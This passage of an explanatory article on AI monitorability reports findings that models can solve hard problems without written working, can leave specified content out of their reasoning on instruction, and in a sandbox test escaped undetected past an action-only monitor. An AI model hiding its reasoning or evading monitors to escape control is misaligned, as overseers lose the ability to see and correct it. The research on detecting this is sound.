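The dispute would matter less if developers could rely on what models write. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2 December 2026) that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives figures from the report. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The best model AISI had tested before could do this only for problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they had difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often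 models do this without being told to.

Watching actions alone isn't a good substitute. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

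OpenAI's view of written reasoning has also become less optimistic. In March 2026, the company published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. By November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, co-written by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, concluded that models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. Better pretraining lets models do more reasoning without writing it down, and reinforcement learning can give them more control over what they write.

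When a model's text doesn't reveal a problem, developers will have more reason to train on its hidden states, but they will also lose more if that training makes the hidden states unreadable.

### What developers say they do

Frontier developers have mostly described using internals to check models rather than train them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that Anthropic plans to include tests for unspoken evaluation awareness in future audits. Pachocki and colleagues note that developers can monitor models through their actions or activations, but that OpenAI has so far also relied on written reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) reports that both companies are discussing how to move beyond monitoring that reasoning.

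Training on internals is an established research topic. Nanda has worked on it at Google DeepMind, and Irpan and colleagues applied their activation loss to Gemini 2.5 Flash as an experiment. In February, Nanda thought it very unlikely that frontier laboratories would soon use such methods in their main training runs, because changing their highly optimised software would be a lot of trouble. Another participant in the discussion estimated that the changes would take a few days at most.

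Goodfire has come closest to offering the method to others. In July 2026 it announced a private beta of Silico, a platform for training language models, and demonstrated it by reproducing RLFR. Some critics had worried since February that the company would sell such techniques to frontier laboratories. Nanda doubted that this was its main plan, because there are only about five possible customers and each could develop the methods itself. He thought companies that fine-tune open models were a more likely market.
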